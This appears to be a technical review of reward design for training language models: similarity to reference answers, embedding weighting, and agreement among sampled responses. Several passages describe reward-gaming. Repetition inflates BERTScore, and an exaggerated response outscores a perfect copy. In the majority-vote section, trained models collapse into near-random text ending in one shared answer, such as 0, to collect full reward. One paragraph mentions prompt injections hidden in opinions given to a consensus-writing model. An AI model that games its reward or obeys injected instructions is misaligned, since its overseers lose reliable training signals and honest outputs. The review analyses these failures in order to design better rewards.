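With 8-billion-parameter preference models, GPRL reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its answers were shorter, with an average length of 1,600 compared with 1,893. Zhang and colleagues' method, using the same kind of preference model as GPRL, reached 39.0% with an average length of 3,249. So most of GPRL's improvement probably comes from how it rescales and monitors the scores, and much less from the ability to represent cycles.

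## Scoring by closeness to a reference answer

Reward heads and preference directions learn from labelled pairs what a good response looks like. If someone has already written a good answer to the prompt, a scorer can do without those labels. It embeds the reference answer, embeds the new response, and uses their closeness as the reward:

r = cos(h_response, h_reference)

A reference answer is specific to one prompt, so it can contain the details that make a response to that prompt correct, such as a date or a diagnosis. A prototype is instead an average of many labelled examples and is used for every prompt.

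The reference can come from a person or a model. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) used explanations that tutors had written for exam questions, while *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) uses the output of a stronger "parent" model. Either way, an exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score. A response that improves on the reference scores lower, so this reward can't encourage a policy to outperform the person or model that wrote the reference.

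The idea comes from reinforcement learning for agents that act in simulated worlds, where a goal is often easier to describe than to program. The agent gets more reward the more its current state resembles the goal. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to measure this resemblance, including distance in space (Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2024) and similarity in meaning (Sontakke and colleagues, 2023). Researchers were already applying the same idea to generated text in 2022, when *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments* rewarded a text generator for matching the token embeddings of a reference text.

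### Comparing parts instead of wholes

A single vector for a whole response can blur its details, so some methods compare smaller pieces. The best-known is BERTScore, which *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses as a reward for a character's spoken answers. A separate encoder, DeBERTa, gives every token in the response and the reference its own embedding. Precision is the average, over the response's tokens, of each token's highest cosine similarity to any reference token. Recall does the same for the reference's tokens, and the reward is the harmonic mean of the two:

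F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Several response tokens can match the same reference token, so repetition can inflate the reward. Suppose a response repeats one token of a four-token reference four times. Ignoring the effect of context on embeddings, its precision is 1. If the repeated token has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other three, recall is 0.625 and the reward is 0.77. A sensible paraphrase whose tokens all match at 0.75 gets only 0.75. *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments* addresses this by looking for the best overall pairing of tokens. If each reference token can be matched only once, the repetitive response's reward drops to 0.625.

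*SDR*, a 2026 paper on chest X-ray reports, embeds each sentence of the generated and reference reports with a frozen encoder and measures the distance between the two sets of embeddings. Sentence order doesn't affect the reward, which suits a report that lists separate findings.

### Replacing a verifier

For mathematics and similar tasks, developers usually set a model's reward with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. In *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*, presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues instead based the reward on a weighted distance between the embeddings of the generated and labelled answers. On one reasoning task, language models trained with this reward performed as well as models trained with the true rewards. It is unclear from the abstract whether the embeddings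 come from the model being trained or from a separate encoder.

This method replaces the program that checks answers, but it still needs reference answers. Where a program can easily compare a final answer with the key, the method saves little even if it performs as well as the program. It would be more valuable for tasks such as writing explanations, which have reference answers but no reliable automatic check. Success on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence that it would work on these tasks, because explanations, unlike short answers, often aren't simply right or wrong.

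The weights in the distance matter because some differences between two answers are harmless. The 2025 paper by Benechehab and colleagues works out the best weights in a simple case. Its reward is

r = −(h − h*)ᵀ U (h − h*)

where h is the model's output, h* is the correct output, and the matrix U sets how much each kind of difference counts. Training has two levels. At the inner level, the policy maximises this reward plus λ times its entropy, a bonus for keeping its outputs varied. The outer level chooses U so that the resulting policy gives the highest probability to the real data. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance Σ around a linear prediction, the solution is

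U = (λ/2) Σ⁻¹

The reward is then, up to a constant, the negative squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference in each direction by how much correct outputs normally vary in that direction.

Suppose the first entry of an embedding tracks wording and has a variance of 4 among good answers, while the second tracks the conclusion and has a variance of 0.25. Response A differs from the reference by (2, 0) and response B by (0, 1). The plain squared distance is 4 for A and 1 for B, so B scores better. Dividing each squared difference by the variance of its entry gives 1 for A and 4 for B, so A, which reaches the same conclusion in different words, scores better.

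The derivation doesn't directly cover text embeddings, and the 2025 experiments used tabular data and simulated control tasks. Estimating the variances for text would also require either several good answers to the same prompt or the assumption that good answers vary in the same way for every prompt. Even then, the weights would reflect how much good answers vary, and that is only a rough guide to which differences matter.

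### Using the policy's own hidden states

A reference can also be ordinary text that the policy is learning to continue. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for fast weight models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. In standard training, a model predicts one token at a time and always receives the true text up to that point, so the training doesn't test how well the memory works when the model continues from its own predictions.

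REFINE divides a training text into chunks and picks one position in each, favouring positions where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain. From each position, the model writes a continuation of a few tokens. REFINE computes the cosine similarity between the model's final-layer hidden states for the predicted continuation and for the true one at each position, then averages the results. GRPO uses this average as the reward, alongside ordinary next-token training. Because the hidden states come from the model being trained, REFINE needs no separate encoder.

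Hwang and colleagues compared this reward with exact match, the share of positions where the predicted token matches the true one. The table shows average scores on 12 tasks with long inputs.

| Training | LaCT-760M | DeltaNet-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| REFINE, exact match | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| REFINE, exact match plus cosine | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| REFINE, negative straight-line distance | 16.8 | 17.0 |
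| REFINE, cosine | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Cosine similarity beat exact match by 0.3 points for LaCT and 0.5 for DeltaNet. Most of the improvement over next-token prediction came from training on short continuations, which helped with either reward. LaCT gained 3.1 points with exact match and 3.4 with cosine similarity, while DeltaNet gained 0.8 and 1.3.

Hwang and colleagues used exact match when they adapted a model to a particular prompt just before it answered, because the model had to memorise details. A similarity reward gives partial credit for a name or number that is close but wrong.

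The cosine reward also works only over short stretches. Average scores rose as continuations grew to five tokens, then fell at seven. The researchers suggest that the reward becomes less sharp as continuations get longer. One likely reason is that REFINE compares the two continuations position by position, so if the model adds one harmless word near the start, every later token is compared with the wrong one. A reward for whole responses would need pooling or a more flexible way of matching tokens.

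Another drawback of using the policy's own hidden states is that the measure changes as the policy trains. In principle, a policy could earn higher rewards by giving all texts more similar hidden states. GRPO doesn't optimize for this directly, since it treats rewards as fixed numbers, and the continued next-token training probably helps keep the hidden states informative. A frozen encoder avoids the problem.

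### Why raw similarities bunch together

Responses to similar prompts share a language, a format and often a subject, so their embeddings share a large common part. Suppose each embedding consists of a common part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a specific part of length 1. The cosine similarity of two responses is then

(9 + inner product of their specific parts) / 10

The similarity ranges only from 0.8, when the specific parts are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. Unrelated parts give 0.9.

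GRPO's rescaling removes this compression if similarity is the only reward, but most developers add similarity to other rewards. If a correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a similarity score that only ranges from 0.8 to 1 has little influence on the total.

Pappone and colleagues ran into this while training an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. They used a separate encoder with 600 million parameters and found that similarities between explanations were generally high. Their solution was to subtract the response's similarity to a generic explanation, which they represented by the average embedding of random texts from the dataset:

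r = 4 × [cos(h_response, h_reference) − cos(h_response, h_generic)]

The factor of 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. The total reward is the sum of this score and separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) applies the same formula to a different problem. A language model reads several people's opinions on a policy question and writes a consensus statement, but one of the opinions may contain instructions meant to hijack the model. The reference is the statement produced without the attack. The generic embedding is the average of 3,000 consensus statements, the scaling factor is 2, and the embeddings come from MPNet, a separate encoder. Two other rewards check the format and whether the statement agrees with the majority. The full defence also includes a detector that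 removes suspicious opinions, so the defence's overall success wouldn't show how much the similarity reward contributes.

Subtracting a response's similarity to a generic text can change the ranking, because the amount depends on the response, whereas subtracting a fixed number would have no effect in GRPO. The subtraction penalises responses that resemble the reference only because they resemble text in general. Apart from the scaling factor, the formula is the two-prototype rule, with the reference as the chosen prototype and the generic text as the rejected one.

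The next table continues the example in which the common part has length 3. The reference is (3, 1, 0) and the generic embedding is (3, 0, 0).

| Response | Similarity to reference | Similarity to generic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, (3, 0, 0) | 0.949 | 1.000 | −0.051 |
| Relevant with extra content, (3, 1, 2) | 0.845 | 0.802 | 0.043 |
| Copy of reference, (3, 1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
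| Exaggerated, (3, 3, 0) | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.187 |

Raw similarity ranks the generic response above the relevant one, and subtraction corrects this. But the formula gives its highest score to a response that exaggerates whatever makes the reference distinctive, and that score is well above a perfect copy's. Real text may not be able to reach that extreme, but training would reward a policy for moving toward it. Subtracting the generic vector from both embeddings before computing the cosine would avoid the problem, because no response could then score higher than a copy.

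Pappone and colleagues had three language models judge pairs of explanations from models trained with different rewards, then converted the results to Elo ratings, a system from chess. The model trained with the similarity reward was rated 1,554. Replacing similarity with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, gave 1,507, and replacing it with a language model's judgement gave 1,481. At these ratings, the model trained with the similarity reward would be expected to win about 57% of comparisons against the ROUGE model and 60% against the other.

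In a related comparison, the three models each answered between 58.0% and 58.1% of reasoning questions correctly. So the choice of reward seems to have affected the explanations much more than the answers, which had their own reward. The experiments support using embedding similarity for explanations, but they don't test raw cosine similarity, so they can't show whether the subtraction helped.

### Similar meaning, different merit

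Subtracting a baseline removes what responses have in common, but the remaining similarity may still reflect topic and wording rather than agreement with the reference. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the reference says "You can safely take these two medicines together." A response that changes "can" to "can't" gives the opposite advice, but its embedding will probably be very close to the reference's because the two share a topic and almost all their words.

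Good answers can also have embeddings that are far apart. If someone asks how to sleep better, one answer might recommend a fixed bedtime and another might recommend less coffee and a cooler bedroom. Both are useful, but they have little in common beyond the subject. If the first is the reference, the second could score lower than "Don't keep a fixed bedtime," which contradicts the reference.

*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) tries to catch negations and factual errors with extra checks. It trains models that answer questions about images and combines three scores:

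S = α × similarity + (1 − α) × [β × consistency + (1 − β) × entity match]

Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the response and the reference answer, which come from a separate encoder, SentenceBERT. To measure consistency, a model trained to recognise contradictions compares the two texts in both directions. The entity match measures how well the named entities in the two texts agree. The reward is +1 if the score S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

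Suppose α and β are both 0.5. A negated answer might score 0.95 for similarity, 0 for consistency and 1 for entities, giving a total of 0.725. A correct paraphrase with scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.8 gets 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. On similarity alone, the negated answer would have ranked higher. The contradiction check helps much less in the sleep example. The two good answers don't contradict each other, but neither implies the other, and their low similarity still lowers the second answer's score.

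### Opinions that sound alike and opinions people share

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies this mismatch in online deliberation, where participants write opinions and vote on other people's. Organisers want to group people with similar views and predict whether a participant would agree with a statement they haven't seen. Measuring distances between text embeddings is an obvious way to do both.

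Blair and colleagues distinguish semantic similarity, which reflects topic and wording, from preferential similarity, which is high when a person who holds one opinion would endorse another. In one example, a participant wants something to be legal and says that religion has no place in politics. A second text opposes this view but keeps nearly all the wording, saying "illegal" and giving religion a place in politics. A third supports the participant's view in different words, calling for secular laws. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gave the opposing text a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the supporting text only 0.82.

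The researchers collected 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. They formed triplets, each containing a participant's own text (the anchor) and two statements, one of which the participant rated higher than the other. An embedding gets a triplet right if the anchor is closer to the higher-rated statement. Four common encoders got 58% to 65% of triplets right, so plain similarity carries some information about agreement. Participants also approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than they approved of the least similar fifth.

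This success could mean that the embeddings represent people's stances, or only that people who agree use similar words. To test which, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' opinions into 875 "hard" triplets. Each triplet has an anchor opinion, a match that keeps the anchor's stance but changes the wording, and a distractor that keeps the wording but reverses the stance. Sentence-T5-XL placed the match closer to the anchor than the distractor 48.3% of the time, which is about chance. The other three encoders did so only 6% to 27% of the time, so they usually placed the opposing opinion closer.

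### The invariance argument

An embedding for preferences should be invariant to wording, meaning that a change of wording alone shouldn't move it. Cosine similarity doesn't have this property. Blair and colleagues split each embedding into a part that tracks stance and values and a part, at right angles to the first, that tracks everything else. If all embeddings have length one, the anchor a's similarity to the preferred statement p, minus its similarity to the other statement n, is

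cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = stance margin + nuisance margin

Each margin is the difference in inner products within one part of the embedding. In the example about religion, a stance margin of 0.10 and a nuisance margin of −0.15 would add up to the observed gap of −0.05.

In ordinary data the two margins often have the same sign, because people who agree tend to write alike. In those cases cosine similarity ranks statements correctly even if it relies mostly on wording. The hard triplets give the margins opposite signs, so cosine similarity ranks the statements incorrectly if it relies mostly on wording.

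The same triplets can correct the problem if they are used for training. Suppose a scorer multiplies the nuisance margin by a weight λ, so that λ = 1 gives ordinary cosine similarity. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

L(λ) = average of ln(1 + e^(−stance margin − λ × nuisance margin))

Blair and colleagues prove that, on hard triplets, every λ in [0, 1) gives a lower loss than λ = 1. The proof assumes that, among triplets with the same stance parts, the nuisance margin never favours the match on average and sometimes favours the distractor. Under this assumption, increasing λ slightly from 0 raises the loss, and because the loss is convex in λ, it keeps rising until λ = 1.

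The theorem doesn't imply that the best weight is zero. Training long enough on only hard triplets could make the weight negative, so that the encoder treats similar wording as a sign of disagreement. The researchers therefore stopped training early.

### Retraining the encoder

To build training data, Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, covering a range of stances. GPT-4o rewrote these opinions into matches and distractors. The researchers then fine-tuned each encoder by training a small number of added weights with the Bradley-Terry loss on differences in cosine similarity. None of the training text came from the 11 test datasets.

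| Encoder | Real triplets, before (%) | Real triplets, after (%) | Hard triplets, before (%) | Hard triplets, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

The gains on hard triplets are large, but some of the improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's way of rewriting, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test versions from the same instructions. The gains of 0.8 to 3.4 points on real votes are better evidence of how much the method helps in practice.

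Those gains also varied by topic. For sentence-T5-XL, accuracy on a Brexit discussion rose from 56.4% to 68.4%, but on a survey about personalising chatbots it fell from 69.7% to 65.9%. An opinion on whether to leave the European Union is easy to reverse, but opinions about chatbots may differ in ways that a simple reversal doesn't capture.

Actual votes helped more than synthetic triplets. For each dataset, the researchers kept sentence-T5-XL frozen and used participants' votes to learn a linear map L that reduces an embedding to 20 numbers. The score for a statement x is

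−|Lᵀa − Lᵀx|²

This method reached 77.6% on real triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, without training on any hard triplets. It needed about 50 labelled triplets per topic to outperform the fine-tuned encoder. In the religion example, similarity after projection was 0.99 for the supporting text and −0.74 for the opposing one.

The frozen embeddings therefore already contained much information about stance that plain cosine similarity did not use. A small neural network did worse than the linear map, with 73.5% accuracy on real triplets and 66.5% on hard ones. Replacing the distance with an inner product left accuracy on real triplets almost unchanged, at 77.9%, but lowered it to 73.3% on hard ones.

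The score also equals −(a − x)ᵀ L Lᵀ (a − x), which has the same form as the weighted distance in *From Data to Rewards*. In that paper's theory the weights come from how much correct outputs vary, while here they come from people's votes, which are a more direct guide to which differences matter.

### From opinions to responses

The split into two margins is algebraic, so it also applies to a reference answer and two candidate responses. If a wrong response resembles the reference's wording more than a right one does, and this difference outweighs the difference in substance, the wrong response will have the higher cosine similarity to the reference. This could happen often during training on reasoning problems, where a solution can follow the reference closely but get one step wrong.

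Blair and colleagues' results are most directly relevant to Gudiño-Rosero's consensus statements, which also support or oppose a policy. Gudiño-Rosero's work uses an MPNet encoder, and the MPNet encoder in Blair and colleagues' tests placed the opposing opinion closer in about 92% of hard triplets. A successful attack that reversed the consensus might therefore lower the similarity score only slightly. The separate reward for agreeing with the majority guards against this.

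The retrained encoder itself is less likely to transfer. It learned to recognise when two texts take the same side, but a response can take the right side and still be incomplete, badly explained or wrong about the details. Blair and colleagues treat wording and style as a nuisance, but people care about a response's clarity and tone. An encoder trained to ignore these would help with checking facts but be much less useful for choosing the better written of two correct answers.

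Retraining also doesn't help with good answers that differ in content from the reference. In a hard triplet, the match expresses the same opinion as the anchor, so the encoder learns that different words can make the same point, but not that advice about bedtimes and advice about coffee can be equally good. For questions with more than one good answer, a scorer could compare a response with several references and use the highest similarity, though someone would have to supply the references.

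A developer could adapt the hard triplets to test an encoder before using it as a reward. For each reference answer, the developer would write a correct paraphrase and a nearly identical copy with one serious error, then count how often the paraphrase scores higher. An encoder that often fails this test needs a separate correctness check or a projection learned from labelled examples.

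## Scoring by agreement with other sampled responses

A scorer can also evaluate responses without labels or reference answers. It samples several responses to one prompt from the same model and rewards each for how closely it agrees with the others. This works if the model's correct responses resemble one another and its mistakes differ from one another.

The idea is older than chatbots. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from speech recognition and machine translation, samples several candidate outputs and picks the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. If similarity is the inner product of embeddings of length one, this means picking the candidate closest to the average embedding, because

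average of (h · hⱼ) = h · (average of hⱼ)

Majority voting applies the same idea to questions with short answers by returning the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard condition for this to work, which is that each sample is independently right more than half the time. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. With five samples, the chance of a correct majority is 68% if each sample is right 60% of the time, and 32% if each is right 40% of the time. The right answer can still win without a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another.

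EMPO, one of the methods surveyed by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, falls between voting and comparing embeddings. It clusters responses by meaning and rewards each one according to the fraction of sampled responses in its cluster.

### How Latent-GRPO finds the centre

Latent-GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Silence the Judge* in January 2026, measures agreement directly in the policy's hidden states. For each prompt, it does the following:

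1. The policy writes eight responses. Latent-GRPO takes the last layer's hidden state at each response's final token and scales it to length one.
2. It averages the eight vectors and scales the result to length one, which gives a first estimate of the centre.
3. It measures the straight-line distance dᵢ from each response to the centre, and the standard deviation σ of those distances.
4. It gives each response a Gaussian weight, e^(−dᵢ²/(2σ²)), which falls quickly with distance.
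5. It moves the centre to the weighted average and scales it to length one again. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to five times.
6. Each response's reward is its negative distance from the final centre, rescaled so that the closest response gets 1 and the furthest gets 0.

Suppose a group has four responses, whose embeddings are unit vectors in a plane at −10, 0, 10 and 90 degrees. Their plain average points at 18.6 degrees, which is outside the cluster of three. The first update moves the centre to 2.7 degrees, and later updates settle it at 0.9 degrees.

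| Direction | First distance | Share of weight in first update | Final reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 0.49 | 21% | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 0° | 0.32 | 34% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 10° | 0.15 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 90° | 1.17 | 0.5% | 0.00 | −1.72 |

The repeated weighting mainly improves the ranking within the cluster. If the plain average were the centre, the response at 10 degrees would score highest only because it leans towards the outlier. The outlier would still come last, with an advantage of −1.64.

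Suppose the outlier was the only correct answer. A program that checked answers would give it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Latent-GRPO gives it −1.72, so training makes the correct answer less likely and all three wrong ones more likely. The calculation cannot detect this because it uses only the positions of the responses.

### What GRPO does to the rewards

Zhang and colleagues describe the rescaling in step 6 as a way to keep training stable, but GRPO cancels it. If m and M are the lowest and highest raw rewards in a group, the rescaled reward is

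R′ = (R − m) / (M − m)

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes M − m:

(R′ − average of R′) / (standard deviation of R′) = (R − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The raw negative distances therefore give the same advantages as the rescaled rewards, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. The rescaling would matter only if developers added another reward, such as one for correct formatting.

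GRPO's rescaling causes a more serious problem. Suppose four correct solutions have embeddings at −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 degrees, a hundred times closer together than in the example above. Their advantages are 0.45, 0.74, 0.53 and −1.72, almost the same as before. A program that checked answers would give all four the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and the prompt would have no effect on training.

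Latent-GRPO produces as strong a training signal from a group of equally good answers as from a group with one bad answer. When the answers are equally good, the signal comes from other differences, such as wording or layout. As the model improves, there are more prompts that it solves on every attempt, so these differences probably account for a growing share of the training signal.

### Do correct solutions cluster?

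The main evidence for clustering comes from 1,000 responses to one grade-school maths problem from GSM8K. GPT-4o rated 913 responses as correct and 34 as incorrect, with the rest in between. The correct ones were 0.249 from the centre on average and the incorrect ones 1.029, about four times as far.

The model solved this problem in 91% of its responses, so the centre would be near the correct ones even if similarity had nothing to do with correctness. A better test would use a problem that the model usually gets wrong, where responses sharing the same mistake might form the dense cluster. The average distances also don't show that wrong answers are scattered, because the 34 wrong responses could all be far from the centre but close to each other. A two-dimensional plot does show them spread out. Zhang and colleagues present similar plots for science and harder maths, but each plot covers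 a single question.

In simulated groups of eight responses, the rank correlation between closeness to the centre and GPT-4o's scores reached 0.927, and the response closest to the centre matched GPT-4o's top choice more than 85% of the time. If most responses in these groups were correct, a random choice might have done nearly as well.

In a broader test, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, sampled ten responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 1,000 maths problems and compared pairs of responses to the same problem. They found no such pattern at the final token, where pairs of correct responses were about as similar as mixed pairs and pairs of wrong ones. But at the token just before the model starts to write its boxed answer, correct pairs were clearly more similar than the others.

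At the start of the answer itself, similarities were close to 1, mainly because correct responses were about to continue with the same text. Similarity there largely measures whether two answers match, which voting measures more directly. The two results may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues used different prompts from the Latent-GRPO work and perhaps a different version of the model. But 1,000 problems are much better evidence than a handful, and they suggest that Latent-GRPO reads the wrong token.

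### Latent-GRPO's training results

Latent-GRPO could still work in training if its rewards are right often enough. Zhang and colleagues compared it with rewards from GPT-4o and, where possible, from a rule that checks the final answer. Open-Platypus is a mixed set of reasoning tasks, many of which a simple rule can't check. Times are for one pass through the training problems.

| Dataset and Qwen3 model | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Rule accuracy (%) | Latent-GRPO accuracy (%) | GPT-4o time (min) | Latent-GRPO time (min) |
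|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.6B | 53.5 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 768 | 431 |
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 64.2 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 1,033 | 492 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 72.1 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 1,412 | 658 |
| MATH, 0.6B | 52.9 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 1,224 | 719 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 65.8 | 42.1 | 78.5 | 1,608 | 812 |
| MATH, 4B | 77.4 | 62.6 | 77.5 | 2,357 | 1,081 |
| Open-Platypus, 0.6B | 34.5 | – | 40.6 | 1,938 | 1,079 |
| Open-Platypus, 1.7B | 56.7 | – | 64.8 | 2,573 | 1,219 |
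| Open-Platypus, 4B | 65.2 | – | 78.1 | 3,522 | 1,633 |

Latent-GRPO had the highest accuracy in every row, though its lead on MATH with the 4B model was negligible. It also beat GPT-4o's rewards on Llama-3.2-3B, by 7.3 points on GSM8K, 9.3 on MATH and 11.2 on Open-Platypus.

The speed-up over GPT-4o is 1.7 to 2.2 times. The assumed limit of two requests a second explains only part of the speed-up. One pass through the 2,000 GSM8K training problems needs 16,000 verdicts, which would take 133 minutes at that rate. Using GPT-4o added 337 minutes for the smallest model and 754 for the largest, although both needed the same number of verdicts. Waiting for replies probably accounts for some of the remaining time, and a judge that handled more requests at once would reduce the speed-up.

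Some of the accuracy baselines look wrong. When trained with correct labels on MATH, the 1.7B model scored 42.1%, well below the 0.6B model's 55.6%. The training run may have failed, or the rule may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. On GSM8K, GPT-4o and the rule should reward nearly the same responses, yet their results differ by 5 to 8 points. Latent-GRPO's advantage may therefore be partly due to weak baselines.

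The comparison also lacks the models' scores before training. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports GSM8K scores of 83.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 88.3% for Qwen3-4B without any extra training. Both are higher than the 73.9% and 82.3% reported after Latent-GRPO training. Different prompts and length limits could explain this, but without a baseline from the same set-up, the table can't show that Latent-GRPO improved the models.

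A second experiment does include untrained models. Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of reasoning tasks and tested on five other benchmarks.

| Model | Average before (%) | Average after, GPT-4o (%) | Average after, Latent-GRPO (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after, Latent-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 77.6 | 67.3 |
| 1.7B | 59.1 | 61.5 | 61.6 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
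| 4B | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

The smallest model got worse overall, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell by more than 10 points. An agreement reward would probably harm a weak model most, because its majority answer is more often wrong. But training with GPT-4o's rewards also lowered the MATH-500 score, to 65.9%, so the cause may be something else in the training set-up.

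Accuracy on GSM8K depended on both the choice of token and the choice of centre. Using the last token beat averaging over all tokens by 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three Qwen3 models. Averaging only selected tokens, such as mathematical operators and the word "therefore", did worse than averaging all of them. Latent-GRPO finds the centre by repeated weighting, which beat a plain average of the responses by 4.1 to 5.4 points and beat K-means clustering and a similarity graph by smaller margins.

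With 1,000 test problems, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so some of these differences could be chance, though they are in the same direction at all three sizes. The timings are less believable, because training with the plain average reportedly took 20 to 24 minutes longer than training with Latent-GRPO, which computes that same average as its first step.

### Aligning only the correct responses

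Hidden-Align, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in June 2026, also makes responses more alike, but first uses a verifier to find the correct ones. It trains the policy with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and adds a second loss:

alignment loss = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of correct responses

The embeddings are the last layer's hidden states just before the boxed answer, where correct responses already have an average similarity of about 0.84. The loss, which has a weight of only 0.001, changes the hidden states directly, whereas Latent-GRPO uses them to compute a reward. Since the verifier has already labelled which responses are correct, a common wrong answer can't pull the other responses towards it.

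Hidden-Align raised average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks from 37.4% to 41.2% with Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% with Qwen3-4B, and from 60.3% to 65.7% with Qwen3-14B. The researchers also tried other losses with the 4B model on four of these benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DAPO alone | 41.7 |
| Pull correct responses together | 49.7 |
| Pull all responses together | 42.6 |
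| Push all responses apart | 45.3 |
| Push correct and wrong responses apart | 41.2 |

Pulling all responses together, whether right or wrong, is the most similar of these to Latent-GRPO, and it gained less than a point. Pushing all responses apart gained more, which is some evidence against the view that agreement itself is valuable.

The full gain also appears only with one combination of settings. Applying the loss four layers earlier gave 44.2%, halving its weight gave 43.8%, and moving it to the end of the response gave 41.0%. Such a narrow peak may be partly due to luck in one training run, although the gains at other model sizes suggest that some of the improvement is real.

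Wang and colleagues also tracked the similarity of correct responses during ordinary DAPO training, without using it as a loss. It rose at first, then fell sharply around steps 400 to 500. So the clustering that an agreement score needs can break down late in training even when a verifier supplies the rewards, and checking the untrained model wouldn't reveal this.

### When the majority is wrong

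Most experiments on training with agreement have used votes instead of embeddings. The usual rule gives a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer matches the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest.

He and colleagues show mathematically what this does to a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy, the new probability would be

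p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps, but as long as the same answer remains the most likely, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

Training on majority votes can do more than make a model more confident in the answers it already gives most often, because training on one problem also changes how it answers others. Early results are often good. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of maths problems. At its best, the trained model's accuracy on other problems was about double that of the original model. On two of the sets, training with majority votes did as well as training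 with correct answers.

On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving. The voting reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because the model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Responses that all give the same answer earn the full reward.

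*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on science questions. On two questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and one about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. Every response in the group did the same, so each received a reward of 1.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent this. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of responses and strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The time to collapse also varied widely between models. The Llama-3.1-8B base model collapsed by step 40, while a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained on worked reasoning lasted through the whole run.

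Rewards for confidence, which need no comparison between responses, fail in a similar way. *No Free Lunch* tested three of them. With one, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. The early gain came mostly from formatting. By step 20, the number of badly formatted responses had dropped from 67 to 3, while the number of correct answers, ignoring format, had barely changed, from 291 to 289. The instruction-tuned version of the model never improved on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 63.6% to 49.6%. Latent-GRPO also starts from instruction-tuned models, which makes its missing baselines a more serious problem.

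### Ways to delay the collapse

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small labelled set, 1% of the training problems in their runs, would have been enough to choose when to stop. Training only on the third of problems with the strongest majorities also delayed the collapse and needed no labels.

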